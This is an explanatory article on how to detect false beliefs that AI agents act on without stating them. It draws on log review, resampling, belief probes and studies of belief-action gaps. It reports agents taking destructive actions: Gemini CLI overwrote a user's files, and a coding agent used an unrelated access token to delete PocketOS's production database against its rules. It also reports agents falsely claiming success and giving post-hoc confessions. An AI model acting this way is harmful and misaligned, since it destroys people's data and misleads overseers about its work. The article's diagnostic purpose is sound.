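# How to find false beliefs that an AI acts on but never states

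## What a silent false belief is

A silent false belief is a mistaken representation of the world that affects what an AI system does but that the system never states. The idea matters mostly for agents, which are language models that repeatedly issue a command, read the result and issue the next command. An agent can work on a company's servers for hours this way, and a mistake about those servers can affect every command without appearing in any text that someone could check.

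Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free disk space in a company's cloud account and to leave customer data alone. The agent lists the storage volumes (virtual disks), picks one named orders-2, writes "cleaning up" and deletes it. The agent believes orders-2 is a test copy, but the volume holds the company's live orders. "Cleaning up" is a fair description of what the agent is doing, so a search of the log for false sentences would find none. The command also looks fine, because it is well formed, names a volume that exists and returns a success message. *World Model Science* (2026), a study of long agent runs, allows for this by scoring the validity of each action separately from the accuracy of the agent's picture of the world.

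### Where the mistake could sit

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's loop into steps. The agent observes its environment, uses its memory to plan and pick an action, carries out the action, and updates its picture of the situation. Errors can enter at any step and carry over into the next round.

The language model inside the loop turns its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token into a long list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a stack of computations called layers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the numbers computed along the way. Many models also write reasoning text before they answer or act. We can therefore look for the idea that orders-2 is a test copy in the commands, the text and the activations, although the text in this example doesn't mention it.

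### Belief as a job

A belief, in the sense that matters here, is a state with a job: it tracks how things are and it steers action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the functionalist version of this. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and believing that an act will bring about something one wants typically causes the intention to do it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the idea into four requirements on a state inside a language model:

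- accuracy, on questions where the model ought to be right
- coherence, so that rewording a sentence leaves the belief alone and negating it flips the belief
- uniformity, meaning that the state works the same way across subjects
- use, meaning that the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output

All four requirements can be met to varying degrees. Accuracy matters even for a false belief, because a state can only be wrong about orders-2 if it gets most other volumes right. A state that marked volumes as copies at random would not be misrepresenting anything. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore start with true beliefs and leave systematically false ones for later, as the harder task.

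A state that tracks without steering is only information. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model can store knowledge as information in its internal states without those being states of belief. Suppose the volume listing had "in use" printed beside orders-2. The activations might well carry that fact, but the deletion might not depend on it. If training had instead left the agent with a habit of deleting anything whose name ends in "-2", whatever the evidence, that habit would steer without tracking. It would be a reflex, and there would be no belief to correct.

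A rival view doesn't require the inner state. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a version on which a system has certain beliefs and desires "if and only if its actions are predicted sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a view of this kind, partly because it is more liberal, in that an explicit inner representation may be enough for belief but isn't necessary. The two views mostly agree, but they differ on the agent with the "-2" habit. On the prediction view, that agent believes orders-2 is a copy if supposing so predicts its actions well enough. There may also be no fact, on this view, about whether the agent believed "test copy", "unused" or "safe to delete", because all three predict the same deletion.

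The job view has a practical advantage for finding errors because an engineer can try to read an inner state and change it, but it also needs more evidence. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein distrusted behaviour as a guide because language models did no long-term planning and could hardly act on the world. That reason is now much weaker, since agents leave long records of consequential choices.

Neither view requires a claim about consciousness, because tracking and steering are causal and prediction concerns behavior. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define belief by its role in guiding the model. They test a proposed indicator of consciousness but say they do not evaluate consciousness itself. Some philosophers tie belief to feeling, such as a disposition to feel conviction, and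 could deny that an AI agent believes anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) doubts that felt dispositions belong in the definition and concludes that a wide range of accounts allow language agents to have beliefs. Readers who remain unconvinced can take "belief" as shorthand for the state that does the tracking and steering.

### What the belief can be wrong about

An agent needs a world model, meaning whatever in the system represents the current state of things and what each action would do. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes a training method in which the agent writes out the current state and the predicted next state before it acts. Either can be wrong, and so can the general knowledge behind them.

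The volume example, as described, is an error about the present state. Wang and colleagues give another, in which a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent misses the error message and keeps issuing commands that make sense only if the first one had worked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) lists a similar case in which an agent misreads a file directory.

The agent could also be wrong about what its action will do. It might correctly represent orders-2 as the live volume but wrongly believe that the delete command saves a recoverable snapshot first. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, has separate labels for made-up state and for believing that a tool can do something it can't.

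The agent can also hold beliefs about general facts, which are stored in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from run to run. For example, it might believe that a trailing number in a volume's name always marks a copy. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent writing database queries assumes that every table has a column called created_at and keeps inventing similar column names.

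One of these errors can cause another. An agent that thinks it knows what a trailing number means has no reason to inspect orders-2, so its false general belief leads to a false belief about this account. The errors need different corrections, though. Checking what the volume is attached to would correct the belief about the account for that run, but the agent could apply the same false belief about trailing numbers to another company's account in the next run. Inspecting the volume also wouldn't correct a mistake about the delete command. For that, the agent would have to read the documentation or try the command on something worthless.

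The error can also occur long before the damage. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) separately records when an agent's maintained picture first fails and when its actions first fail. The mistake about orders-2 might date from the first listing, twenty commands before the deletion.

### How the belief can stand to the text

"Silent" covers more than one situation.

| Relation of the false belief to the text | What the log might contain |
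|---|---|
| Never mentioned | "Cleaning up." |
| Taken for granted in passing | "Freed 40 GB; the test copy was the largest item." |
| Stated only when asked | "Cleaning up." When the engineer later asks what orders-2 was, the agent answers that it was a test copy. |
| A different belief stated while the false one guides the action | "orders-2 is the live volume", followed by its deletion as a copy |

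The passing mention is a borderline case. The sentence is about size, and the mistake is in the phrase "the test copy". A careful reader would catch it, but a checker that tests only what each sentence asserts could miss it.

Asking a model what it believes may create the belief. Smith and colleagues raise this problem about a model's view of whether a scenario is realistic, since the model may never have considered the matter until someone asked. Similarly, an agent that never represented orders-2 as anything in particular could still say afterward that it was "a test copy", because that sounds like a sensible reason for what it did. People are also said to believe things they may never have considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most people would be said to believe that there are fewer than eleven planets, but that it is implausible that each of them has stored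 this belief separately. One common answer is that they can quickly derive it from something they have stored.

There is evidence that a model can hold rival representations at once, which would make the seemingly paradoxical case in the last row possible. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told models that the capital of France is New York and tracked how strongly Paris and New York were each represented in the activations while the model reasoned. Both answers can be present and compete, so the answer a model writes may differ from the one that leads it to issue a command.

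### Lies, false statements, wrong goals and slips

Other failures can lead an agent to delete the same volume. If the agent represents orders-2 as live and writes that it removed a test copy, it is lying. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) define lying as a model stating something it believes is false. Smith and colleagues, who discuss this work, do not expect a detector built for such lies to catch a model that is merely mistaken. A perfect lie detector would therefore not fire in the original example. Honesty training appears to have the same limitation, because it rewards statements that match what the model believes.

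If the agent sincerely writes the false statement "orders-2 is a test copy" in an answer, people would usually call that a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as inaccurate world modelling in a form the user can observe. Its test requires a reference world model (a specification of what is true), a statement of which parts of it the model can see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its observable claims is false by that standard.

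A silent false belief is the same inaccuracy without the claim. How sharp that distinction is depends on what counts as expressing a claim. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a payment page has a "Confirm Payment" button, and the agent tries to click a "Submit" button that does not exist. That command reveals the error because it names something that isn't there. The command to delete orders-2 names something real, and nobody can extract "this is a test copy" from it, since an agent that knew it wasn't a test copy but had no regard for customers would have issued the same command. Liu and colleagues write that actions as well as text can imply a false world, so they might want to count the volume case. But their formal test requires a claim to check, and they let the evaluator decide how to extract one.

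That careless agent represents orders-2 as live but wants the space more than the orders, so its goal is wrong. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps to predict the third. An animal's desires are fairly easy to guess, but a language model's beliefs and desires are often both uncertain, so a deletion alone can't show whether the model had a false belief or a wrong goal.

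In a slip, the agent has the right belief and the right goal and does the wrong thing anyway. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, offer a measure for this. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available action, given the belief decoded from the agent's activations, minus the expected value of the action it took:

gap = max over a′ of E[value(a′)] − E[value(a)]

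Suppose deleting a test copy is worth 1, deleting the live orders is worth −999, and leaving the volume alone is worth 0. If an agent gives probability p to "orders-2 is a copy", the expected value of deleting orders-2 is p − 999(1 − p), so the agent should delete it only if p is above 0.999.

- At p = 0.01 it almost certainly has the right belief. If it deletes anyway, the gap is about 989, and this is a slip.
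- At p = 0.95 the gap is 49. The belief leans the wrong way, but most of the fault lies in taking the gamble.
- At p = 1 the gap is zero.

So this measure does not detect a firmly held false belief, because deletion is the correct act given what the agent believes. It can also miss a wrong goal. An agent that cares only about free space values both deletions at 1, so it shows no gap either.

Slips do seem to happen. Okcu and colleagues ran the model gpt-oss-20b through a small text maze with a key and a locked door, and describe three failures in which it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had written its reasoning. These figures are uncertain because Okcu and colleagues had to infer the model's values from its choices, and the inferred values predicted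 only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four actions to choose from. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a model playing a treasure-hunting game stated the correct belief but then neither changed its preference between two boxes nor moved.

A slip is hard to distinguish from the case in the last row of the table above. Okcu and colleagues collected the model's reports about blocked directions in queries separate from the run in which it acted, so the model may have acted on a false belief during the run and answered from a true one when queried. They say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

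### What an investigator needs access to

An investigator who has only the log can read the agent's stated beliefs and try to reconstruct the rest. An investigator who can also run the model can question it, or give it new choices and work out its revealed belief, which is the belief that best explains those choices given some assumption about its goal. Smolin and Wilder infer a degree of belief this way from a model's answers to 16 different prompts about each case.

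Running the model also allows resampling, which is rerunning it many times from one point in a transcript, often after an edit, and counting how often an action recurs. In the volume example, an investigator could cut the log just before the deletion and run the model from there a hundred times with the log unchanged and a hundred times with an added line saying that orders-2 serves the live shop, using a harmless replica of the account. If deletions fell from 90 without the line to 3 with it, a false belief would be the leading explanation, although the line might also have worked as a hint to be careful. If they stayed near 90, a wrong goal, a slip or a reflex would look more likely.

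None of this requires access to the model's internals. Decoding beliefs does, because it relies on tools that read the model's activations, such as probes (small classifiers trained to predict a fact from the activations). Experiments that edit the activations to see whether the action changes also require this access. Researchers have it for any model whose weights are public, but for a closed commercial model, only the developer and outsiders it approves can do this work.

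## Finding the mistaken belief behind a failed agent run

When an agent's run fails, often the only evidence left is the log, which records the agent's commands and their results but not its beliefs. Some commands defeat their own purpose unless a particular thing is true. If that thing was false, the agent may have mistakenly believed it when it ran the command.

### Working backward from the log

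The reviewer first needs to know what was really the case at each point in the run. File timestamps, database history and the hosting company's records are better sources for this than the agent's own summary, which may repeat the mistake. The review itself has four steps:

1. Find the first action that makes sense only if something false were true. Whether an action makes sense depends on the goal, so the reviewer assumes for now that the agent was trying to do what the user asked.
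2. Write the false thing down as a sentence that someone could check. "The agent was confused about the folder" is too vague, but "a folder exists at this path" will do.
3. Find the last observation before the action that bore on that sentence, such as a command's output, a file listing or a line in the instructions.
4. List the other explanations for the action, and look for places in the log where they predict something different.

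The third step helps show what needs fixing. Sometimes the last observation contradicted the belief and the agent ignored it. In an example from *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent tries to switch from a chat with Mike Chen to a chat with Mark Johnson. The click fails and the page still shows Mike's chat, but the agent sends Mike the message about Mark's password anyway. In other runs, no observation supported or contradicted the belief, and the agent assumed it was true.

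The agent's observation can also be false. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents just after a database write. In some copies of these runs, they undid the write but kept the message reporting that it had succeeded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over and completed 28% of the tasks, compared with 45% when the message truthfully reported a failure. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since the failure message also stated explicitly that no data had changed. An agent that trusts a false success message is misinformed, so fixing the tool that produced the message may help more than changing the model.

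### Gemini CLI: a folder that didn't exist

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), Gemini noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there instead. The command to create the folder, mkdir, failed, but Gemini ran the move commands anyway.

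The Windows move command does different things depending on what is at the destination. If a folder is there, the file goes into it. If nothing is there, the command renames the file to the destination's name. With made-up file names, the sequence looks like this:

| Command | Result if the folder exists | Result without the folder |
|---|---|---|
| move a.txt to "project" | a.txt is inside the folder | a.txt is now a file called "project" |
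| move b.txt to "project" | b.txt is inside the folder too | b.txt is now "project", and the contents of a.txt are gone |
| move c.txt to "project" | All three files are inside | c.txt is now "project", and the contents of b.txt are gone |

Only the last file survived. Given the plan Gemini had announced, even the first move makes sense only if the destination folder exists. A reviewer who had only the commands would also need the second move, because someone might want to rename a.txt to "project". But nobody who wants to keep two files gives both the same name, so the mistaken belief is that the destination folder exists.

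Two other explanations for the moves fit the evidence less well. Gemini might have believed that the move command creates a missing folder, a mistake about the command rather than the disk, but then it would have had no reason to run mkdir first. Gemini might also not have cared about the files, but when Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked it to undo its changes, it tried to recover the files from the folder that had never existed. The false belief that the folder existed explains both the moves and the failed recovery, even though Gupta's instructions had changed in between.

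It is harder to rule out that Gemini was following its plan by rote, issuing each move because it came next, without representing the folder as existing or missing. The rescue attempt doesn't rule this out, since by then Gemini could have inferred where the files should be from its own earlier commands. The log alone isn't enough to tell which happened, but resampling might be. For example, we could add a line just before the first move that says the folder is missing, then resample from there. If Gemini then stopped, that would at least show that its moves depend on information about the folder.

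The output of mkdir was the last thing Gemini observed about the folder. If mkdir printed an error, Gemini missed it, and if it printed nothing, Gemini assumed the command had worked. The session log is where to check which happened. Gupta attached the log to a bug report, and the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to the log. In the analysis, Gupta emphasizes that Gemini did not look at the disk after mkdir to check that the folder was there.

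### PocketOS: one command and several possible beliefs

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. Crane, the company's founder, describes the run in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, without realizing that it also allowed deletions across the whole account. The agent sent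 Railway a single deletion request, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

The request contains an operation, volumeDelete, and the ID of a volume. It doesn't mention staging or production. Assuming that the agent wanted to finish its task without destroying the business, it must have had something wrong, but several false sentences would do:

- "This volume belongs to staging", a mistake about the present state.
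- "Deleting this volume will only affect staging", a mistake about what the action does.
- "We can undo this deletion." Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) that Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the request that the agent used took effect at once. An agent that knew about the dashboard could have expected the same grace period.

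The agent may also have had no belief about the matter. Abdelwahab writes that an agent often doesn't know that production and staging mean different things, or has a wrong model of the difference. Only the wrong model is a false belief. An agent that doesn't know the two differ might delete a production volume without ever believing it was a test copy.

Carelessness also remains a possible cause. Cursor had instructed the agent not to run irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent would have overstepped even if the volume had held only test data. So a false belief about staging may explain why the damage was so large, but it can't fully explain why the agent deleted anything.

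The inference is weaker here than for Gemini CLI because it rests on one command. Gemini issued a series of move commands and then attempted a rescue, and each step could have contradicted the candidate belief. For PocketOS, the most useful detail in the session log would be the source of the volume's ID. If the ID came from a listing that labelled the volume as production, the agent ignored evidence, but if it came from a staging configuration file, the agent had some reason to think the volume was part of staging.

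After the deletion, PocketOS first ran on a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the database, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all of it. Crane had first reported that the recent backups vanished along with the volume, so a reviewer who accepted that report would have started from a mistake. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

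### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is only weak evidence of which candidate belief led to the deletion, even though it seems to settle the question.

The model wrote the confession after the deletion, when it could see the log, the outcome and Crane's question, so it could have answered without drawing on whatever produced the deletion command. A different model could read the same log, pretend to be the agent and write nearly the same confession, because a wrong guess about staging is the most natural explanation of those events. Investigators could test this with models that had nothing to do with the deletion. If those models gave the same explanation, the original confession would add little to what the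 log already showed. Gemini even worded its apology to Gupta as a log review, writing, "My review of the commands confirms my gross incompetence."

The parts of a confession that can be checked against records are more useful than the rest. The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume ID and hadn't read Railway's documentation, and a log can confirm or refute both claims. It also quoted its instructions, and Crane found the quotation consistent with Cursor's documented rules and the project's own. "I guessed" is harder to check, because no command in the log corresponds to a guess. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* similarly cautioned readers that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

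Agents can be wrong even about what they did. In May 2026 a Railway customer reported that Railway's own agent said it had erased a volume and created a new one (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that both changes were marked "Discarded" in the customer's screenshots, which meant they had never taken effect. If an agent can report a deletion that didn't happen, its report of the belief behind a deletion deserves at least as much doubt.

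Reasoning text is better timed because the model writes it before acting, but it can also be a justification. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Advani (2026) examined runs in which the model Qwen3-Max-Thinking failed a task but announced success. In its reasoning text, the model gave reasons why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

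The agent's confession is still worth collecting as a source of candidate beliefs. For example, "the deletion will only affect staging" is precise enough to test by resampling, regardless of who proposed it.

### How common these errors are

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count agent failures that look like Gemini's or the one at PocketOS. None of them counts silent false beliefs separately, and their categories often combine false beliefs with other problems.

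For missed changes in the environment, the closest match to the Gemini case is a test in *MIRAGE-Bench*. The researchers stopped runs at a point where the last action had had no effect, then asked each model for its next step. In simulated office chats, for instance, they replaced the new page with the previous one, so that a switch to another person's chat had visibly failed. The share of responses counted as hallucinated ranged from about 20% to 56%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the low end and two Llama models at the high end. These models are now old, and the researchers chose stopping points that were likely to cause trouble, so the figures don't measure how often agents miss a failed step in ordinary work.

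The category is also too broad for our purposes. It includes agents that noticed the failed step but responded badly, for example by filling a file with assumed salaries because they couldn't reach the person who knew the real ones. Other agents in the category stated their false belief, writing in their reasoning text that they should now be in the new chat. The labels also contain errors. The language model that scored the responses, o4-mini, agreed with human annotators on about 76% of a sample of 160.

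False assumptions are one of seven failure categories in Wang and colleagues' study of long tasks. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs with an agreement of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with one human annotator at 0.84 on 40 runs, and the researchers then used it to label failures at scale. False assumptions, memory limits and forgotten instructions together made up 27.5% of the failures.

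The share of belief errors could be higher than 27.5%, because other categories may include some of them. The earlier example of an agent that misses a permission error comes from the environment category, and almost the same example appears under accumulated errors. Both categories belong to the 72.5%, so a run like Gemini's could count under either one and add nothing to false assumptions. The false assumptions also include an agent that typed an invented name into a contact form despite instructions not to invent personal details, which looks more like disobedience than a false belief about the world. The categories overlap deliberately, since they describe different aspects of a run and one run can have several labels, but this means nobody can work out a rate of false beliefs from the totals.

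*Agent-Diff* reports cases of invented state. It used a language model to label 4,032 runs by nine models on business software, half with the software's documentation and half without. The share of runs containing a hallucination was 21.2 percentage points lower with documentation. In one run without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize files into a "hub", a feature that the file-storage company Box introduced in July 2025. The model tried a different feature and got empty responses. It then looked at the existing collections, found only "Favorites" and reported success. With the documentation, it used the right commands and completed the task.

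This comparison is more informative than a plain count because the researchers changed what the agents could read and kept the tasks the same. It suggests that many of the inventions start with missing knowledge about the software, but it doesn't show that the documentation corrected a false belief in each case. Haiku may have correctly believed that it hadn't created a hub, and documentation would still have helped by keeping it from getting stuck.

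### False claims of success

Advani measured how often agents that fail a task say that they succeeded. The main data are 9,876 runs by eight model families on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compared the final database with the correct one, and 1,730 runs had failed. Advani sorted those by the wording of the agent's last message:

- 616 (36%) claimed success, for example by saying that a refund had gone through.
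- 753 (44%) admitted failure or handed the customer over to a human.
- 361 (21%) were ambiguous.

People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This check may explain the low rate, but telecom was the only setting that allowed it and had just 15 such cases.

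Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, a set of tasks in which coding agents use everyday apps and finish by recording either success or failure in a database. The agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (76%). These counts exclude two agent designs that always record success. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

An unstated false belief can lie behind an agent's false claim of success. An agent that wrongly reports a refund may have missed an error message and sincerely believe that the refund went through. It may also be lying, or producing the kind of sentence that usually ends a customer service chat without representing the refund at all. Reviewing the log can narrow this down. If the log contains a refund command and an error, the agent may have missed the error. Without a refund command, there is nothing the agent could have mistaken for a successful refund.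 Many of the AppWorld cases look like they lack such a command, since the strongest sign of a false success there was that the agent read a lot of data and changed little or nothing before declaring the task finished.

A command can also do exactly what the agent asked and still leave a false belief in place. Pakhomov and colleagues had agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, with values they had to look up. The agents declared 1,074 runs finished. In 393 of them (37%), the grid held a wrong value that the software had correctly confirmed as stored. The agent's mistake was believing that the value belonged there, so a reviewer who only checked that each command had worked would have missed it.

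Language models may not be reliable enough to review thousands of runs for false successes. Advani tried five of them as judges on the customer service runs, with several different prompts. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges also rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that wrongly claimed success, apparently because they took confident wording as evidence. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it needed new examples to work well on a different kind of task.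 For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the log with the state of the environment.

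## Inferring beliefs from a model's choices

A log contains only the choices that a model happened to face. An investigator can determine a revealed belief more precisely by offering the model new choices with known gains and losses.

### The threshold rule

Suppose an action gains G if some claim is true and loses L if the claim is false, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent gives the claim probability p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when

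p > L / (L + G)

An agent that acts therefore gives the claim at least this probability, provided that G and L reflect what it cares about and that it picks the better option. With G = 1 and L = 1,000, which are close to the earlier stakes for orders-2, the threshold for deleting the volume is again about 0.999.

Suppose the agent deletes the volume but says, when asked, that there is a 70% chance it is a test copy. At 70%, the deletion has an expected value of 0.7 − 300 = −299.3, so the agent's answer is inconsistent with its choice under the values we assumed. The rule can't distinguish between three possible explanations: the 70% was not the probability that guided the deletion, the agent cares much less about the orders than we assumed, or it made a mistake.

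A single choice only puts a bound on the model's belief, but several choices with different stakes can narrow the range. A bet that wins 9 or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 10%, and one that wins 4 or loses 1 is worth taking if it is above 20%. If a model accepts the first bet and declines the second, investigators can infer a revealed probability between 10% and 20% without asking the model for a number. A model may accept a bet in one run and decline the same bet in the next, so investigators need a version of the rule that allows for noise.

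### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder built such a version and tested it on nine models, using 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were profiles from a US health survey, and the model had to judge whether each patient had chronic kidney disease. The other cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and from social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

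The model answered 16 prompts about each case:

- One asked for a probability as a number.
- Two asked for a rating, either from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or as one of five probability ranges.
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve asked for a decision under stated stakes. Four of these gave a probability threshold, four offered a bet, and four said how much worse a missed case would be than a false alarm.

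The twelve prompts with stakes form matched sets. For instance, a threshold of 10%, a bet that wins 9 or loses 1, and a missed case that is nine times as bad as a false alarm all call for the same choice.

Smolin and Wilder then assume that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. This is the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no prompt j, the chance that the model says yes is

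logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The numbers α_j and β_j belong to the prompt and stay the same for every case. Together they set the belief at which the model says yes half the time, and β_j, which has to be positive, sets how sharply it switches. As an illustration, take α = 4.39 and β = 2. The model then says yes 18% of the time when z is 0.05, half the time when z is 0.10, and 83% of the time when z is 0.20. With a much larger β, it would follow the threshold rule almost exactly.

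To test the assumption, they fitted these numbers on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. These predictions would fail if the model's answers had no common belief behind them.

For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for less capable models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one barely improved the predictions. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could also predict decisions in a domain and a style of prompt that they had left out of the fitting.

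In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence against distrusting everything models say about their beliefs. For strong models, at least on questions like these, asking is an easy and fairly accurate way to measure the belief that guides the choice.

The method may be circular because it uses the stated probability to set the scale of z. If a model always said 30% when it acted as if the probability were 60%, the method would record its belief as 30%, and its answers would still predict each other. But the model would then seem to act at beliefs far below the thresholds in its instructions, so comparing the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones can help detect this problem. In Smolin and Wilder's comparison for three models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds,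 and Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't worded as a bet, which might reflect risk aversion rather than a different belief.

The belief can also change within a run. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote several separate passages of reasoning about the same case and gave several probabilities after each. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. A fresh copy of the model may therefore not believe what the agent believed during a failed run, so an investigator should instead question a copy of that run, cut off just before the mistake.

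A model's choices can also be coherent when its belief is false. For example, a model might assign a sick patient a 3% chance of kidney disease and decline every bet that is unattractive at those odds. The investigator still has to know which belief to ask about and compare the inferred belief with the facts. In these experiments, the researchers chose the question in advance and described the stakes, but nobody told the PocketOS agent what would happen if it was wrong about the volume.

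### Studies that found a mismatch

Other researchers have found models acting against their stated beliefs. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured each model's confidence about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet up to a fixed amount. The models bet on the side their own confidence favored in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against it in most cases.

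Each model mostly chose the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule, so the bets weren't random. Most of the models were also able to bet, since six of the seven always picked the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin and lopsided odds.

A betting mistake could produce this pattern without any mismatch in belief. Suppose a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 80%. Given that estimate, "no" is the better bet because "yes" is overpriced, but a model that bets on what it expects to happen will choose "yes". The coin test wouldn't detect this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is more likely. So some of the mismatches may come from poor betting, and we can't tell how many from the 79% figure.

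In a simpler task from the same study, which leaves less room for this kind of error, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. Most models showed only a moderate tendency to do this, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were practically unrelated. Good calibration, meaning that events a model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, correlated only weakly with consistency, with an average correlation of 0.17 across all the experiments.

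Pal and colleagues measured confidence in several ways, such as asking the model for a number or looking at the probabilities of its possible answers. The measured consistency depended on the method. They accept that the methods can't all be measuring the same underlying belief, and think bad measurement and erratic behavior plausibly both contribute to the gap.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found that the wording of a question had a large effect on how well a model's predictions matched its choices. The researchers used the Trust Game, in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to give back. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age or education affect trust or the amount sent. Each model then played the game as 50 different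 characters. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted order of the groups and their order in the game, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The median correlation ranged from 0.00, for Llama 3.1 8B predicting dollar amounts, to 0.83, for Gemma 2 27B on the same question. Llama 3.1 70B's stated ranking of age groups was the exact reverse of the ranking in its play (−1.00) when the question was about trust in general, and matched it perfectly (1.00) when the question was about dollars sent in the game. Extreme correlations are easy to get with only a few groups to rank, but the play was the same in both comparisons, so the stated belief must have changed with the question. This case also differs considerably from a silent false belief, because the model's opinion is about how older people behave, not about its own situation.

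*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) comes closer to the threshold rule. It penalized models for wrong answers and let them abstain. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalty was high. They would have avoided large losses by abstaining according to that confidence. Here stated confidence seems to be a better guide to what the models know than their choices are, so an investigator who inferred beliefs from the choices alone would have concluded that the models were far too confident.

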